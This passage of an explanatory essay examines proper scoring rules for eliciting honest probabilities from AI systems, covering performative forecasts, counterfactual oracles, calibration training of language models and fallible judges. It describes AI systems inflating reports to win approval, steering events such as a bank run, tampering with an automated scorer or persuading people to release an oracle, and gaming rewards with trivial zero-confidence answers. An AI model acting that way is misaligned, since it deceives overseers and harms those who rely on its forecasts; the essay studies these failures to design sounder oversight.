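The engineers also have to know how much approval is worth to the system. If they set the bar at 0.8 but approval is worth 0.09, the system will report at least 0.8 whenever its actual probability is at least 0.5. If approval is worth only 0.01, the system will report a probability of 0.65 honestly, and the engineers will refuse a change they should approve.

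The questioner might estimate this value for a person from a commission or a promotion. For an AI system, it may come from training that also rewarded finished tasks, and the developers may not know how strong that reward is relative to the score. The reports provide some evidence, because under the quadratic score the empty range below the bar has a width, here 0.2, equal to the square root of what approval is worth. The engineers could measure that gap and add it to the break-even probability. But a system that foresaw this could make a few reports inside the gap to hide it.

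Lovén and Tarkoma's model also leaves out the problem that Savage raised, because it scores every report against an outcome, whether or not the questioner grants permission. The engineers could do this by later testing the refused changes on a copy of the software. If they can score only the approved changes, a system that is refused gets neither permission nor a score, and 0.8 is no longer the right threshold.

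### A theorem about honest AI reports

*Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* (Lovén, 2026), a July preprint, has a more reassuring result. In its setup, a questioner has a public baseline forecast, and an AI system has private information that improves on it. The system reports how good its information is, and the questioner scores the forecast implied by that report with a relative of the spherical score. Lovén proves that the system does best by reporting honestly, whatever the quality of its information and whatever the questioner believes about it.

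Lovén calls this part of the result classical. It follows from using a strictly proper score, provided that different levels of information lead to different forecasts. The new work concerns a ratio that measures the stability of one mathematical model of oversight. Lovén finds that the ratio stays below 1, at no more than about 0.73, when the scored outcome has two to four dimensions, though part of the argument relies on numerical calculations that he describes as semi-rigorous. The ratio exceeded 1 in every case he sampled with six or seven dimensions, but honesty is still the best strategy in any number of dimensions.

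The theorem makes much the same assumptions as Savage's argument. The questioner observes the outcome, the system cares only about its expected score, and no decision follows from the report. Lovén explicitly excludes systems with other incentives. The theorem could apply to a system that forecasts tomorrow's traffic on a website, if its training rewards only the score and nobody acts on the forecast. It doesn't apply to the system that wants its software changes approved, which will say 0.8 when it believes 0.7 even though the score is strictly proper.

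## When the forecast changes the event

Part of the fourth premise is that the report doesn't affect the event. That is safe to assume about rain. But when a newspaper forecasts that a bank will run out of money, customers may rush to withdraw their savings. Similarly, a forecast that a share price will rise can lead people to buy the shares. Researchers call such forecasts *performative*.

This forecaster always gets a score, unlike the geologist whose advice decides whether anyone drills. But she has no single belief to report, because she expects the event's probability to depend on which forecast she gives.

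### Forecasts that stay correct

Suppose an analyst publishes the probability that a company's share price will rise this month. Many investors follow her, so if she states r, the probability of a rise becomes

q = 0.3 + 0.5r.

If she says 0.2, the probability becomes 0.4, and if she says 0.9, it becomes 0.75. Only 0.6 is a *fixed point*, a forecast that is still correct after people have heard it. An honest report must now be a fixed point, because otherwise she wouldn't believe her own number once she had published it.

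On a graph with the report on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis, a fixed point is where the curve meets the diagonal, the line on which the two are equal. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. If an extra percentage point in the report always moves the probability by less than a point, the curve meets the diagonal only once.

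If an event's probability jumps as the forecast changes, there can be no fixed point, meaning no forecast that equals the probability it produces. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example about Covid-19. Officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases is above 0.5, and distancing always works. Few cases follow any forecast above 0.5 and many cases follow any other forecast, so no forecast is correct. If the officials instead imposed distancing with a probability equal to the forecast, a forecast of 0.5 would be correct.

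There can also be several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system forecasts a bank run. If it states r, the probability of a run becomes

r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of these forecasts is correct once it is made. The same bank can be unlikely to fail or very likely to fail, depending on which of these honest forecasts is made.

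### Why the honest forecast loses

The analyst's expected quadratic score is still 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)². The last term is her loss from inaccuracy, and q(1 − q) is her loss from unpredictability, which is largest when the event has an even chance. When q was a fixed belief, her report affected only the loss from inaccuracy, but now that q depends on her report, the report affects both losses.

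| Report | Probability of a rise | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from unpredictability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |

She scores best by reporting 1, even though the probability of a rise is only 0.8 when she does. Reporting that a rise is certain makes it easier to predict, which raises her expected score by more than the overstatement lowers it.

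Even a small lie raises her expected score. If she says 0.61 instead of 0.6, the probability becomes 0.605. She loses 0.000025 for inaccuracy, the square of the 0.005 gap between her report and the probability, but gains about 0.001 because the event is more predictable. The same reasoning applies at almost any fixed point between 0 and 1, under any smooth, strictly proper score. A small lie fails to raise her expected score only where the forecast has no influence on the event, or where the convex curve G is level, as it is at 0.5 for the quadratic score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the relation between forecast and event is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth relations, the chance that the best report is a fixed point between 0 and 1 is zero.

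In the bank example, honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected quadratic score of 0.91. But if the AI system announces that a run is certain, the probability of a run becomes 0.946, and the system's expected score is also 0.946. A system that maximizes only its expected score would therefore start a panic at the bank, even though it could have honestly forecast a run probability of 0.1.

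### How wrong the best report can be

The size of the error depends on the score as well as the forecaster's influence. Let s be the amount by which the event's probability rises per unit of the report. For a yes-or-no event, the best report differs from the resulting probability by at most

s × G′(r) / G″(r),

ignoring signs, where G′ is the slope of the convex curve and G″ measures how sharply it bends. A steep curve makes steering the event more rewarding, and a sharply bending one makes inaccuracy more expensive.

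Under the quadratic score, the gap between the report and the resulting probability is at most s times the report's distance from one half. Even weak influence can still matter. If a report of r makes the probability 0.64 + 0.2r, the honest report is 0.8, but the report with the highest expected score is 0.9, which makes the probability 0.82. The logarithmic score limits the gap to about 0.22 times s, compared with 0.5 times s for the quadratic score. With the logarithmic score, the analyst would report about 0.82 instead of 1, and the probability of a rise would be 0.71.

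A questioner can make the error as small as desired by using an exponential score, whose curve is e^(Kr), and choosing a large K. The curve's slope divided by its bend is 1/K everywhere. With K = 50, the analyst's best report is 0.62 and the probability is 0.61. But a misstatement that costs one cent near 0.5 then costs about $2,700 near 0.75, roughly 270,000 times as much. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score that guarantees a small error has stakes that vary enormously in this way. They warn that an AI system trained on such a score might become much worse at forecasting where the stakes are low.

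The exponential score also makes the forecaster prefer some fixed points to others. Its curve always rises, so the AI system in the bank example would report a probability near 0.9, which would be almost accurate but would still cause the run.

With three or more outcomes, even this remedy fails. For any given strength of influence, there is an amount of error that no proper score can rule out. The proof constructs a case in which the forecaster, by moving her report sideways along a contour of the bowl-shaped function G, pushes the real probabilities uphill. Misreporting then raises her expected score, whatever the bowl's exact shape.

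To see how large the errors might be in practice, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts of five outcomes under the quadratic score. They generated 1,000 random linear relations between forecast and probabilities, found the best report in 948 of them, and abandoned the rest after two minutes of computation each. The average error, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities, was 0.10, which is about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the cases, the error was above 0.138, equivalent to moving about ten points. Nobody knows how closely these random relations resemble real ones, but the errors appeared without specially chosen examples.

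### Training that leads to a fixed point

All these results assume that the forecaster accounts for how each report would change the event. An AI system might not learn to do that. Suppose a developer publishes a system's forecast many times, observes how often the event happens, and makes that frequency the next forecast. In the share example, a system that starts at 1 moves to 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.65, and approaches 0.6. At each step, the developer chooses the forecast that would have scored best if the event's probability had stayed the same.

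Ordinary gradient training can have the same effect. After each outcome, the developer adjusts the system in the direction that would have raised its score for that outcome. Under the quadratic score, the average adjustment is proportional to q − r, so it is zero only at a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the developer could make this average adjustment at every step, a forecast that started near a fixed point would settle there, provided that the steps were small and the forecast's influence there was weak enough. They do not prove this for adjustments after single outcomes, but they cite a similar result by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues.

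Reinforcement learning can instead teach the system to report 1. This happens if the system tries different reports and training reinforces whichever score higher, because a report of 1 scores highest. The outcome therefore depends on the training method as much as on the scoring rule. A developer can also reintroduce steering without noticing by trying many training procedures and keeping the one whose forecasts score highest, since this selects procedures that produce predictable events.

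A questioner can also measure success by *regret*, which compares a forecaster's score with what other forecasts would have scored on the same outcomes. An analyst who always reports 1 averages 0.80, but a report of 0.8 would have averaged 0.84 on those outcomes. Under mild conditions, a forecaster's average regret approaches zero in the long run if and only if her average error does. Prediction markets have a similar advantage if each trader can barely move the price. Such a trader gains little by steering the event, so the market price ends up close to a fixed point.

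None of these methods searches for the best fixed point. In the bank example, repeated updating from 0.5 leads to 0.1, while repeated updating from 0.7 leads to 0.9, so the starting point determines whether a run is likely.

### Conditional forecasts

In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster could give two probabilities of many cases, one with distancing and one without. The first is 0 and the second is 1, whatever the officials decide after reading them, because the forecast affects the number of cases only through that decision. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly forecasts temperatures under several pollution scenarios.

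Boeken and colleagues prove that, if the questioner knows only which things can influence which, a correct forecast is sure to exist exactly when the conditions separate the forecast from the outcome. Roughly, the forecast may affect the outcome only through the conditions, and no hidden factor may affect both the conditions and the outcome. This is hard to guarantee in practice. For example, a frightening forecast may make people stay at home even if the officials do nothing.

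But a proper score may not elicit a correct forecast even when one exists. The forecaster is again scored only on the condition that occurs, and in the earlier choice between two projects, she gained by lying about the project that wasn't chosen. Boeken and colleagues show that, in general, even the forecast that gets tested may be false.

In one example, an event has a probability of 0.5 under the first condition and 0.25 under the second. The second condition occurs if the forecaster gives at most 0.4 for the first and at least 0.4 for the second; otherwise, the first occurs. An honest forecaster gets the first condition and expects a quadratic score of 0.75. If she gives 0.4 for both, she gets the second condition and expects a higher score, 0.79, even though her forecast for that condition is off by 0.15. The incentive to lie remains if the condition is chosen at random a third of the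 time, because she then expects 0.76 from honesty and 0.78 from lying.

The impossibility result generalizes this example. Under all the usual strictly proper scores, a slightly wrong forecast of an easy event scores higher than a correct forecast of a hard one. If the easy event happens only when the forecaster makes that slightly wrong forecast, and the hard event happens otherwise, her best strategy is to lie. This situation is contrived, but a questioner who knows nothing about how people will respond to the forecast can't rule it out, so no ordinary score with this property can guarantee honest forecasts.

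Boeken and colleagues offer two ways around the result. The first applies when the questioner always takes the action that the forecasts make look best. The forecaster receives whatever the outcome is worth to the questioner, much as Savage's geologist receives a share, plus a small proper score for her forecast about the action taken. The share makes her want the best action, and the score gives her a strict incentive to be honest about it. The score must be too small to make a worse action attractive to her, so the questioner needs to know a minimum difference in value between the actions.

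The second solution charges the forecaster for inaccuracy alone. In the share example, a charge of (r − q)² would be zero for a report of 0.6 and 0.04 for a report of 1, so steering would gain the analyst nothing. The questioner doesn't know q but can estimate the charge from repeated outcomes. Suppose the analyst's forecast covers two similar companies whose shares rise or fall independently, each with probability q. For two outcomes, the formula in Boeken and colleagues' paper reduces to multiplying the two gaps between outcome and report:

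(first outcome − r) × (second outcome − r).

If she says 0.6, the charge is 0.16 when both shares rise, 0.36 when neither does, and −0.24 when only one does. When q is also 0.6, these charges average to zero. If she says 1, the average is 0.04. The questioner therefore needs only two outcomes to set the right incentive, though a single charge may differ greatly from the actual squared error.

This method requires several independent outcomes under the same forecast. A health service may have them if several patients receive the same forecast, but a newspaper can't observe the same bank run twice. If there are several fixed points, the forecaster is indifferent among them, since each has an expected charge of zero.

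### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong proposed a different remedy, which scores the forecast only when it cannot influence the event. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe it for an *oracle*, an AI system that can act only by answering questions. As a worst case, they assume that the oracle is extremely capable and that some possible answer would persuade people to release it from confinement.

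Before anyone sees an answer, a random device decides whether to hide it, with, say, a 1 in 100 chance of hiding it. If the device hides the answer, nobody ever reads it, and an automated program waits for the outcome and scores the system with a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, the system receives a score of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer.

The system can earn points only when nobody reads its answer, so it does best to report what it expects to happen in that case. Suppose the share price has a 0.4 chance of rising when the analyst publishes nothing. An AI system in her place would report 0.4, because claiming 1 would lower its expected score. It also wouldn't gain by persuading readers to release it, because it earns no points once someone has read its answer.

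This also gives the system a well-defined question when there is no fixed point. In the Covid-19 example, it would forecast many cases, since officials who see no forecast impose no distancing. The officials need this forecast even though their response will make it false. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about warnings of future risks, which ought to prevent what they predict.

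For other purposes, the answer is the wrong one, because it gives the probability of a rise if nobody reads the forecast. If investors read the forecast of 0.4, the probability becomes 0.5. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 with its forecast hidden, publishing a forecast of 6 raised its profit to 7.8. Only a published forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

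The scheme also limits what the questioner can ask, because a program must be able to score the answer without help from people who have read it. To learn whether a medical treatment works, someone must try the treatment in the cases where the answer is hidden. The questioner cannot read the hidden answers, even when they are urgently needed. If people respond by asking a second system the same question and reading its answer, the first system may base its forecast on how they react to that answer.

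Commenters on *problems with counterfactual oracles* point out that hiding answers less often wastes fewer of them but slows learning. If one answer in a hundred is hidden, the system gets one useful score per 100 questions. Some also worry that scoring published answers as zero could interfere with training, and suggest skipping those cases instead.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which the hidden cases occur only in the world model the system uses for planning, so people can read every real answer. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019), Stuart Armstrong argues that the basic idea can also work without a reward, using a system that predicts how a sequence continues.

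The original scheme removes the incentive to manipulate only if the system's sole goal is a good score on the current question. If its goals also include good scores for later copies of itself, it may use a published answer to help them. The automated scorer must also be secure, since a capable system might find it easier to tamper with the scorer than to forecast the event, and it could do so through a hidden answer that nobody would read.

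Several firms using the scheme could also undermine one another. If they hide their forecasts at different times, each system's hidden forecast is scored while people are reading the other systems' forecasts. Suppose several systems forecast the same share price and all give the same number r. The others' forecasts still move the price, so each system's best forecast is close to 0.3 + 0.5r, and together they settle near 0.6 instead of 0.4.

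## Training language models to state probabilities

In Savage's theory, a score is a payment to someone who already has a belief and wants the money. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that such a payment doesn't work for a *language model*, an AI system that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word. A questioner can promise to pay a model according to its Brier score, but the model can't receive the money, and it isn't clear that it would want it.

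Developers can still use the score in training. They adjust the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, so that high-scoring forecasts become more likely.

### From payment to training signal

Suppose a developer trains a model on past events. The model forecasts the same event four times, with some randomness, and outputs 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The event happened, so the quadratic scores are 0.36, 0.64, 0.84 and 0.96, with an average of 0.70. The developer makes the forecasts that scored above the average more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to how far each score is from the average. The forecast of 0.8 gets the largest increase, even if the evidence suggested that the event wouldn't happen.

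A single outcome is a poor guide to an event's probability, but the errors average out over many questions. If 30% of events with similar evidence happen, forecasts of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have average scores of 0.78, 0.78, 0.70 and 0.54. Training therefore favours 0.2 and 0.4 over 0.8 and moves the model towards 0.3.

Training can change both a model's belief and the probability it reports, whereas Savage's method pays people to report beliefs they already hold. The model's score may rise because it uses the evidence better, or only because it now states a different probability for the same evidence, and the developer can't tell which from the score alone.

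Small details of the training method can also undo a proper score's incentives. A common version divides each score's difference from the group average by the spread of scores in the group. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, leave out this step to preserve the incentives. Suppose the model gives forecasts of 0.1 and 0.3, and a quarter of such events happen. The forecast of 0.3 is closer and has the higher average score. But with only two forecasts, dividing by the spread gives the better score +1 and the other −1, however small the gap. The forecast of 0.1 scores better whenever the event doesn't happen, which is three quarters of the time, so training favours 0.1.

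After training, the scoring stops and the developer relies on the model's habits carrying over to new questions. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. In their example, a system trained to answer questions about weather reports might learn to give its own best estimate, or to give whatever answer the developer would mark as correct. Both habits earn the same reward on questions about temperature, which the developer can check. But they may lead to different answers about whether the sun was shining, which the reports don't record.

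### What next-word training scores

A language model's first stage of training, *pretraining*, already uses a proper score. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every *token*, which may be part of a word). The developer adjusts the weights to raise the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next word. Machine-learning researchers describe this as minimizing *cross-entropy loss*, which is the average logarithmic score with its sign reversed.

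The score is strictly proper, so a model scores best when its probabilities match how often each word follows the preceding words in the training text. The score depends on what someone wrote, whether or not it was true. If 30% of sentences that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney", the model scores best by giving "Sydney" a probability of 0.3, even though Sydney is not the capital.

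Sometimes the two coincide, as with multiple-choice questions, where the next letter in a text is usually the right answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's results for its model GPT-4 on such questions. After pretraining, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to A, B, C and D closely matched how often each was right. The match was much worse after *reinforcement learning*, a later stage that rewards whole answers.

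A language model can state falsehoods confidently even when its word probabilities are well calibrated. If it has learned nothing about someone's birthday, it gets the best expected score by giving each of the 365 dates the same probability. If it then picks a date at random, it will almost always be wrong, but the sentence will look as certain as one giving a well-known date because the reader doesn't see the word probabilities.

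*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argued that models that predict text well can be expected to state falsehoods even under ideal conditions. Kalai and colleagues extend the argument. They expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once. They think a finished product could avoid such errors. For example, a program could look up answers in a database and otherwise say "I don't know", though it would be very bad at predicting text.

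### Does a model have one probability?

Savage's first premise was that the forecaster has one definite probability to report. A questioner can look for a language model's probability in several places, such as the probabilities it assigns to the words in its answer or the confidence it states when asked. The questioner can also ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears, or train a *probe*, a small program that estimates the probability from the model's internal calculations.

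Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared several of these on the same answers. They had used reinforcement learning to train a model to answer questions from HotpotQA, a collection in which each question requires facts from more than one paragraph. The model was right 63% of the time.

| Source of the probability | Average quadratic score | Calibration error | Chance of rating a right answer above a wrong one |
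|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model states | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Probe of the model's internal state | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Second model trained to judge the answers | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.66 |

The *calibration error* is the average gap between the probabilities and how often the answers were right, so lower is better. In the last column, random numbers would score 0.50.

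The stated confidence was nearly always above 90%, so it did not separate right answers from wrong ones. The word probabilities separated them best but were far too high. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so by the time it writes the answer, the words are almost certain to follow. The probe looks well calibrated, but giving 0.63 every time would have scored 0.77, slightly more than the probe.

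Asking a model the same question several times can reveal uncertainty that a single answer doesn't show. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of early 2025, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. But repetition doesn't reveal a mistake that the model makes consistently. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, although the correct answer is 1.

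These methods can disagree, and it isn't obvious which of them, if any, measures a belief. Some critics say that language models can't have beliefs because they only predict words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of training with the way a model achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans keep track of what is true, at least in some areas. A model might do the same because tracking the truth helps it predict text.

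They propose four standards for deciding whether something inside a model counts as a belief:

- **Accuracy.** The readings should mostly be right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence.** They should obey the rules of probability and stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
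- **Use.** The model should rely on the thing being read when it produces its answers.

A probe can meet the first standard but fail the second. An earlier team's probes could tell true sentences from false ones, but their training included sentences like "Penguins can fly" and no negated ones like "Penguins cannot fly". Herrmann and Levinstein report that on one set of common facts, adding negated sentences reduced the probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

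Researchers can test for use by altering the supposed belief inside the model and seeing whether its answers get worse. Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four standards as matters of degree and leave open whether language models meet them well enough to have beliefs. If they don't, researchers can still use a proper score to train a model to state useful probabilities, but the model has no belief for an honest report to match.

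### Do the probabilities fit together?

Outsiders can test one of these standards, coherence, without looking inside the model. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models for separate forecasts of logically related events. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election, a trader can guarantee a profit by betting against both at those odds. The researchers measured inconsistency in ten kinds of related forecasts by the size of this guaranteed profit under the logarithmic score.

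Forecasters with more consistent answers also tended to have better quadratic scores, with a correlation above 0.9 for some of the checks. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model that assigns 50% to every event and to its opposite passes the simplest check. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to pass particular checks, the forecasts didn't become more accurate and did no better on other checks.

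Researchers disagree about how common inconsistency is. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models already handled mutually exclusive and nested events reliably. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) calls inconsistency "the rule rather than the exception", because forecasting systems ask a model about each event separately and nothing requires the answers to be consistent.

The difficulty of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven current models on problems with a hidden cause. For example, a model has to judge from a source's record whether the source of a report is careful or careless. It might put the chance that the source is careful at 0.6, and the chance that the report is true at 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. It should then put the overall chance that the report is true at 0.6 × 0.9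 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7. Potash asked for each probability separately and compared the model's direct answer for the overall chance with the one its other answers implied.

For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the average gap was less than two percentage points. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, it was equivalent to about nine points for a probability near 50%. All the models mostly passed simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1.

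Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were equally inconsistent on average. GLM's inconsistencies mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce them, but many of Gemini's persisted across wordings. Longer reasoning didn't make a model more consistent.

In every model, answers with large gaps were also less accurate, with an average error in log-odds 2.2 to 4.8 times that of consistent answers. A questioner could therefore use the gap to identify unreliable answers before knowing any outcomes. However, Potash compared the models on only 95 problems, and each prompt contained all the evidence. The strongest models come close to having one definite probability on such problems, but they may be less consistent about real events.

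### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

When developers use reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, they usually give the model 1 point for a right answer and 0 otherwise. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Stating a confidence level doesn't change the reward.

The same grading is common in the tests that developers use to compare models. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". A model that always guesses therefore outranks an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Savage made the same complaint about multiple-choice tests in schools.

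Kalai and colleagues suggest adding a *confidence target* to the instructions of existing tests. With a target of 75%, for example, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and "I don't know" earns 0. An answer with chance p of being right has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.75. For any target t, the penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t).

This is a weakly proper score, like the geologist's share in the oil company. It rewards the model for answering when its probability is above the target, so the questioner learns only whether the probability is above or below the target. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a similar reward, which gave half a point for abstaining. When they asked it for probabilities, its calibration error was 0.31, compared with 0.37 after training with a right-or-wrong reward.

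### Adding a proper score

To get precise probabilities, Damani and colleagues have the model state an answer and a confidence q. They give it 1 point if the answer is right and subtract a quadratic penalty, which is (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one. If the answer has chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The expected reward is highest when the model states a confidence of p, which makes the last term zero and leaves p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected reward of 0.36, and one with a 50% chance has 0.25. The answer most likely to be right always has the highest expected reward, so the penalty doesn't push the model towards worse answers.

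That result depends on the point the model gets for a correct answer. The model chooses the answer it states its confidence in, much as the forecaster in an earlier example could steer the questioner to the project that was easier to predict. Without the point, a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn a perfect score. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated but never right.

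A logarithmic penalty can cause the same trouble even with the extra point. An answer that is certain to be wrong, with a confidence of 0, is worth 0. An answer with a 10% chance of being right, and an honest confidence, is worth

0.1 + 0.1 log 0.1 + 0.9 log 0.9 = −0.23.

The certainly wrong answer in fact beats every answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

The convex curves from Savage's theory explain the difference. The curve for the quadratic penalty is −p(1 − p), which starts at zero with a slope of −1. The reward for a right answer adds p, which cancels this initial slope and gives p², a curve that never falls as p rises. The logarithmic curve is infinitely steep at zero, so no finite bonus can cancel its slope there. A larger bonus narrows the range of probabilities where the model gains by giving a worse answer, but can't eliminate it.

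Damani and colleagues tested this with a simple prediction task. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities, and had to predict the next draw or give an invalid answer. With the logarithmic penalty, it learned to give the invalid answer with a confidence of 0 almost every time. With the quadratic penalty, it kept making real predictions and was right 34% of the time. On HotpotQA, where the model could find good answers more often, training with the logarithmic penalty didn't lead it to give invalid answers almost every time.

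### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model by current standards, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to find the answer, so the model had to learn how much it could conclude from the rest. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

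| Training | Right on HotpotQA | Calibration error | Right on other questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With quadratic penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| With logarithmic penalty | 59.5% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 0.21 |

The quadratic penalty almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, with only slightly fewer right answers. It also beat the alternatives on the other questions, but the model's stated confidence was still off by an average of 21 percentage points. When the model gave several incompatible answers to one of these questions, their confidences often added up to more than 1.

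On HotpotQA, the average quadratic score rose from 0.63 with the right-or-wrong reward to 0.79 with the quadratic penalty. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 62% would have scored about 0.76. Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting general overconfidence, and the rest came from giving higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones.

A model can also look well calibrated on a single test by coincidence. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward gave almost all its answers a probability of 85% to 100%. It looked well calibrated on a set of common-sense questions only because it happened to get about 90% of them right.

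The model trained with the penalty also wrote an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer before stating a confidence. The analysis helped, but the penalty mattered more. When the researchers told this model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA was still only 0.09. Prompting the model trained without the penalty to write such an analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

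The method worked less well with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Compared with right-or-wrong training, it lowered the calibration error from 0.36 to 0.23 on HotpotQA and from 0.29 to 0.17 on other questions.

### Forecasting real events

Forecasts of news events fit Savage's set-up more closely, because the model doesn't choose the event. One question in the study by Turtel and colleagues was whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 2026. The model saw only articles published by 15 January, and a separate system determined the outcome from later ones. The model's forecast in training doesn't affect the outcome, so the model can't raise its score by influencing the event, as it might with a published forecast.

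Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, on 7,076 such questions. They trained a separate version with each of five strictly proper scores, kept the other settings the same, and tested each version on 965 new questions. Two of the scores come from the *beta family*, which lets a questioner choose where on the probability scale errors matter most.

| Score used in training | Average quadratic score | Average logarithmic score | Calibration error |
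|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.814 | −0.559 | 0.110 |
| Quadratic | 0.835 | −0.519 | 0.057 |
| Logarithmic | 0.835 | −0.513 | 0.043 |
| Spherical | 0.832 | −0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta, weighted towards low probabilities | 0.832 | −0.522 | 0.045 |
| Beta, weighted towards one half | 0.827 | −0.554 | 0.095 |

Every trained version scored higher than the original model. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.75. A forecaster who knew only that 28.5% of the test events happened, and gave that probability every time, would have scored 0.796. The original model beat that score by about 0.018 and the best trained versions beat it by about 0.039, so training roughly doubled the model's advantage.

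All five scores have the same best report, so they should lead to the same forecasts given unlimited training and a flexible enough model. But real training stops earlier, and different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently. The beta score weighted towards one half did worst, perhaps because most of the events were unlikely. At 0.1, its curve bends less than a thousandth as sharply as it does at 0.5, so training does almost nothing to make the model distinguish a 5% chance from a 10% one.

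The differences among the other four scores are small, and the main comparison used only one training run for each. The longest-writing version also produced about seven times as much text during training as the shortest, so some versions used more computation than others. Three of the researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, the company whose software produced the questions.

Developers can train this way only on questions that already have answers. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks on forecasts that resolve in 2028. Anyone can use them now to see whether a model's forecasts contradict one another, but can't tell whether the forecasts are accurate until the outcomes are known.

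## When an AI system is scored by a fallible judge

Some questions have a definite answer that nobody can reliably check, such as whether a program has a security fault. An engineer who reviews the code may overlook the fault. A developer scoring an AI system's forecasts about programs then has to use the engineer's verdict, or *label*, in place of the truth. This breaks the third premise, that the questioner observes the event and computes the score from it.

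### The probability of a verdict

Suppose an AI system states the probability that a program has a fault, and a reviewer then reads the program without seeing the system's report. She finds 30% of faults and raises no false alarms. The system is 90% sure that one program has a fault. The chance that she will flag it is therefore

0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

The quadratic score is still strictly proper, but the event it scores is now the reviewer's verdict. A report of 0.27 has an expected score of 0.80, while the honest report of 0.9 has an expected score of only 0.41. A developer who reads the 0.27 as the chance of a fault will think the program is probably safe.

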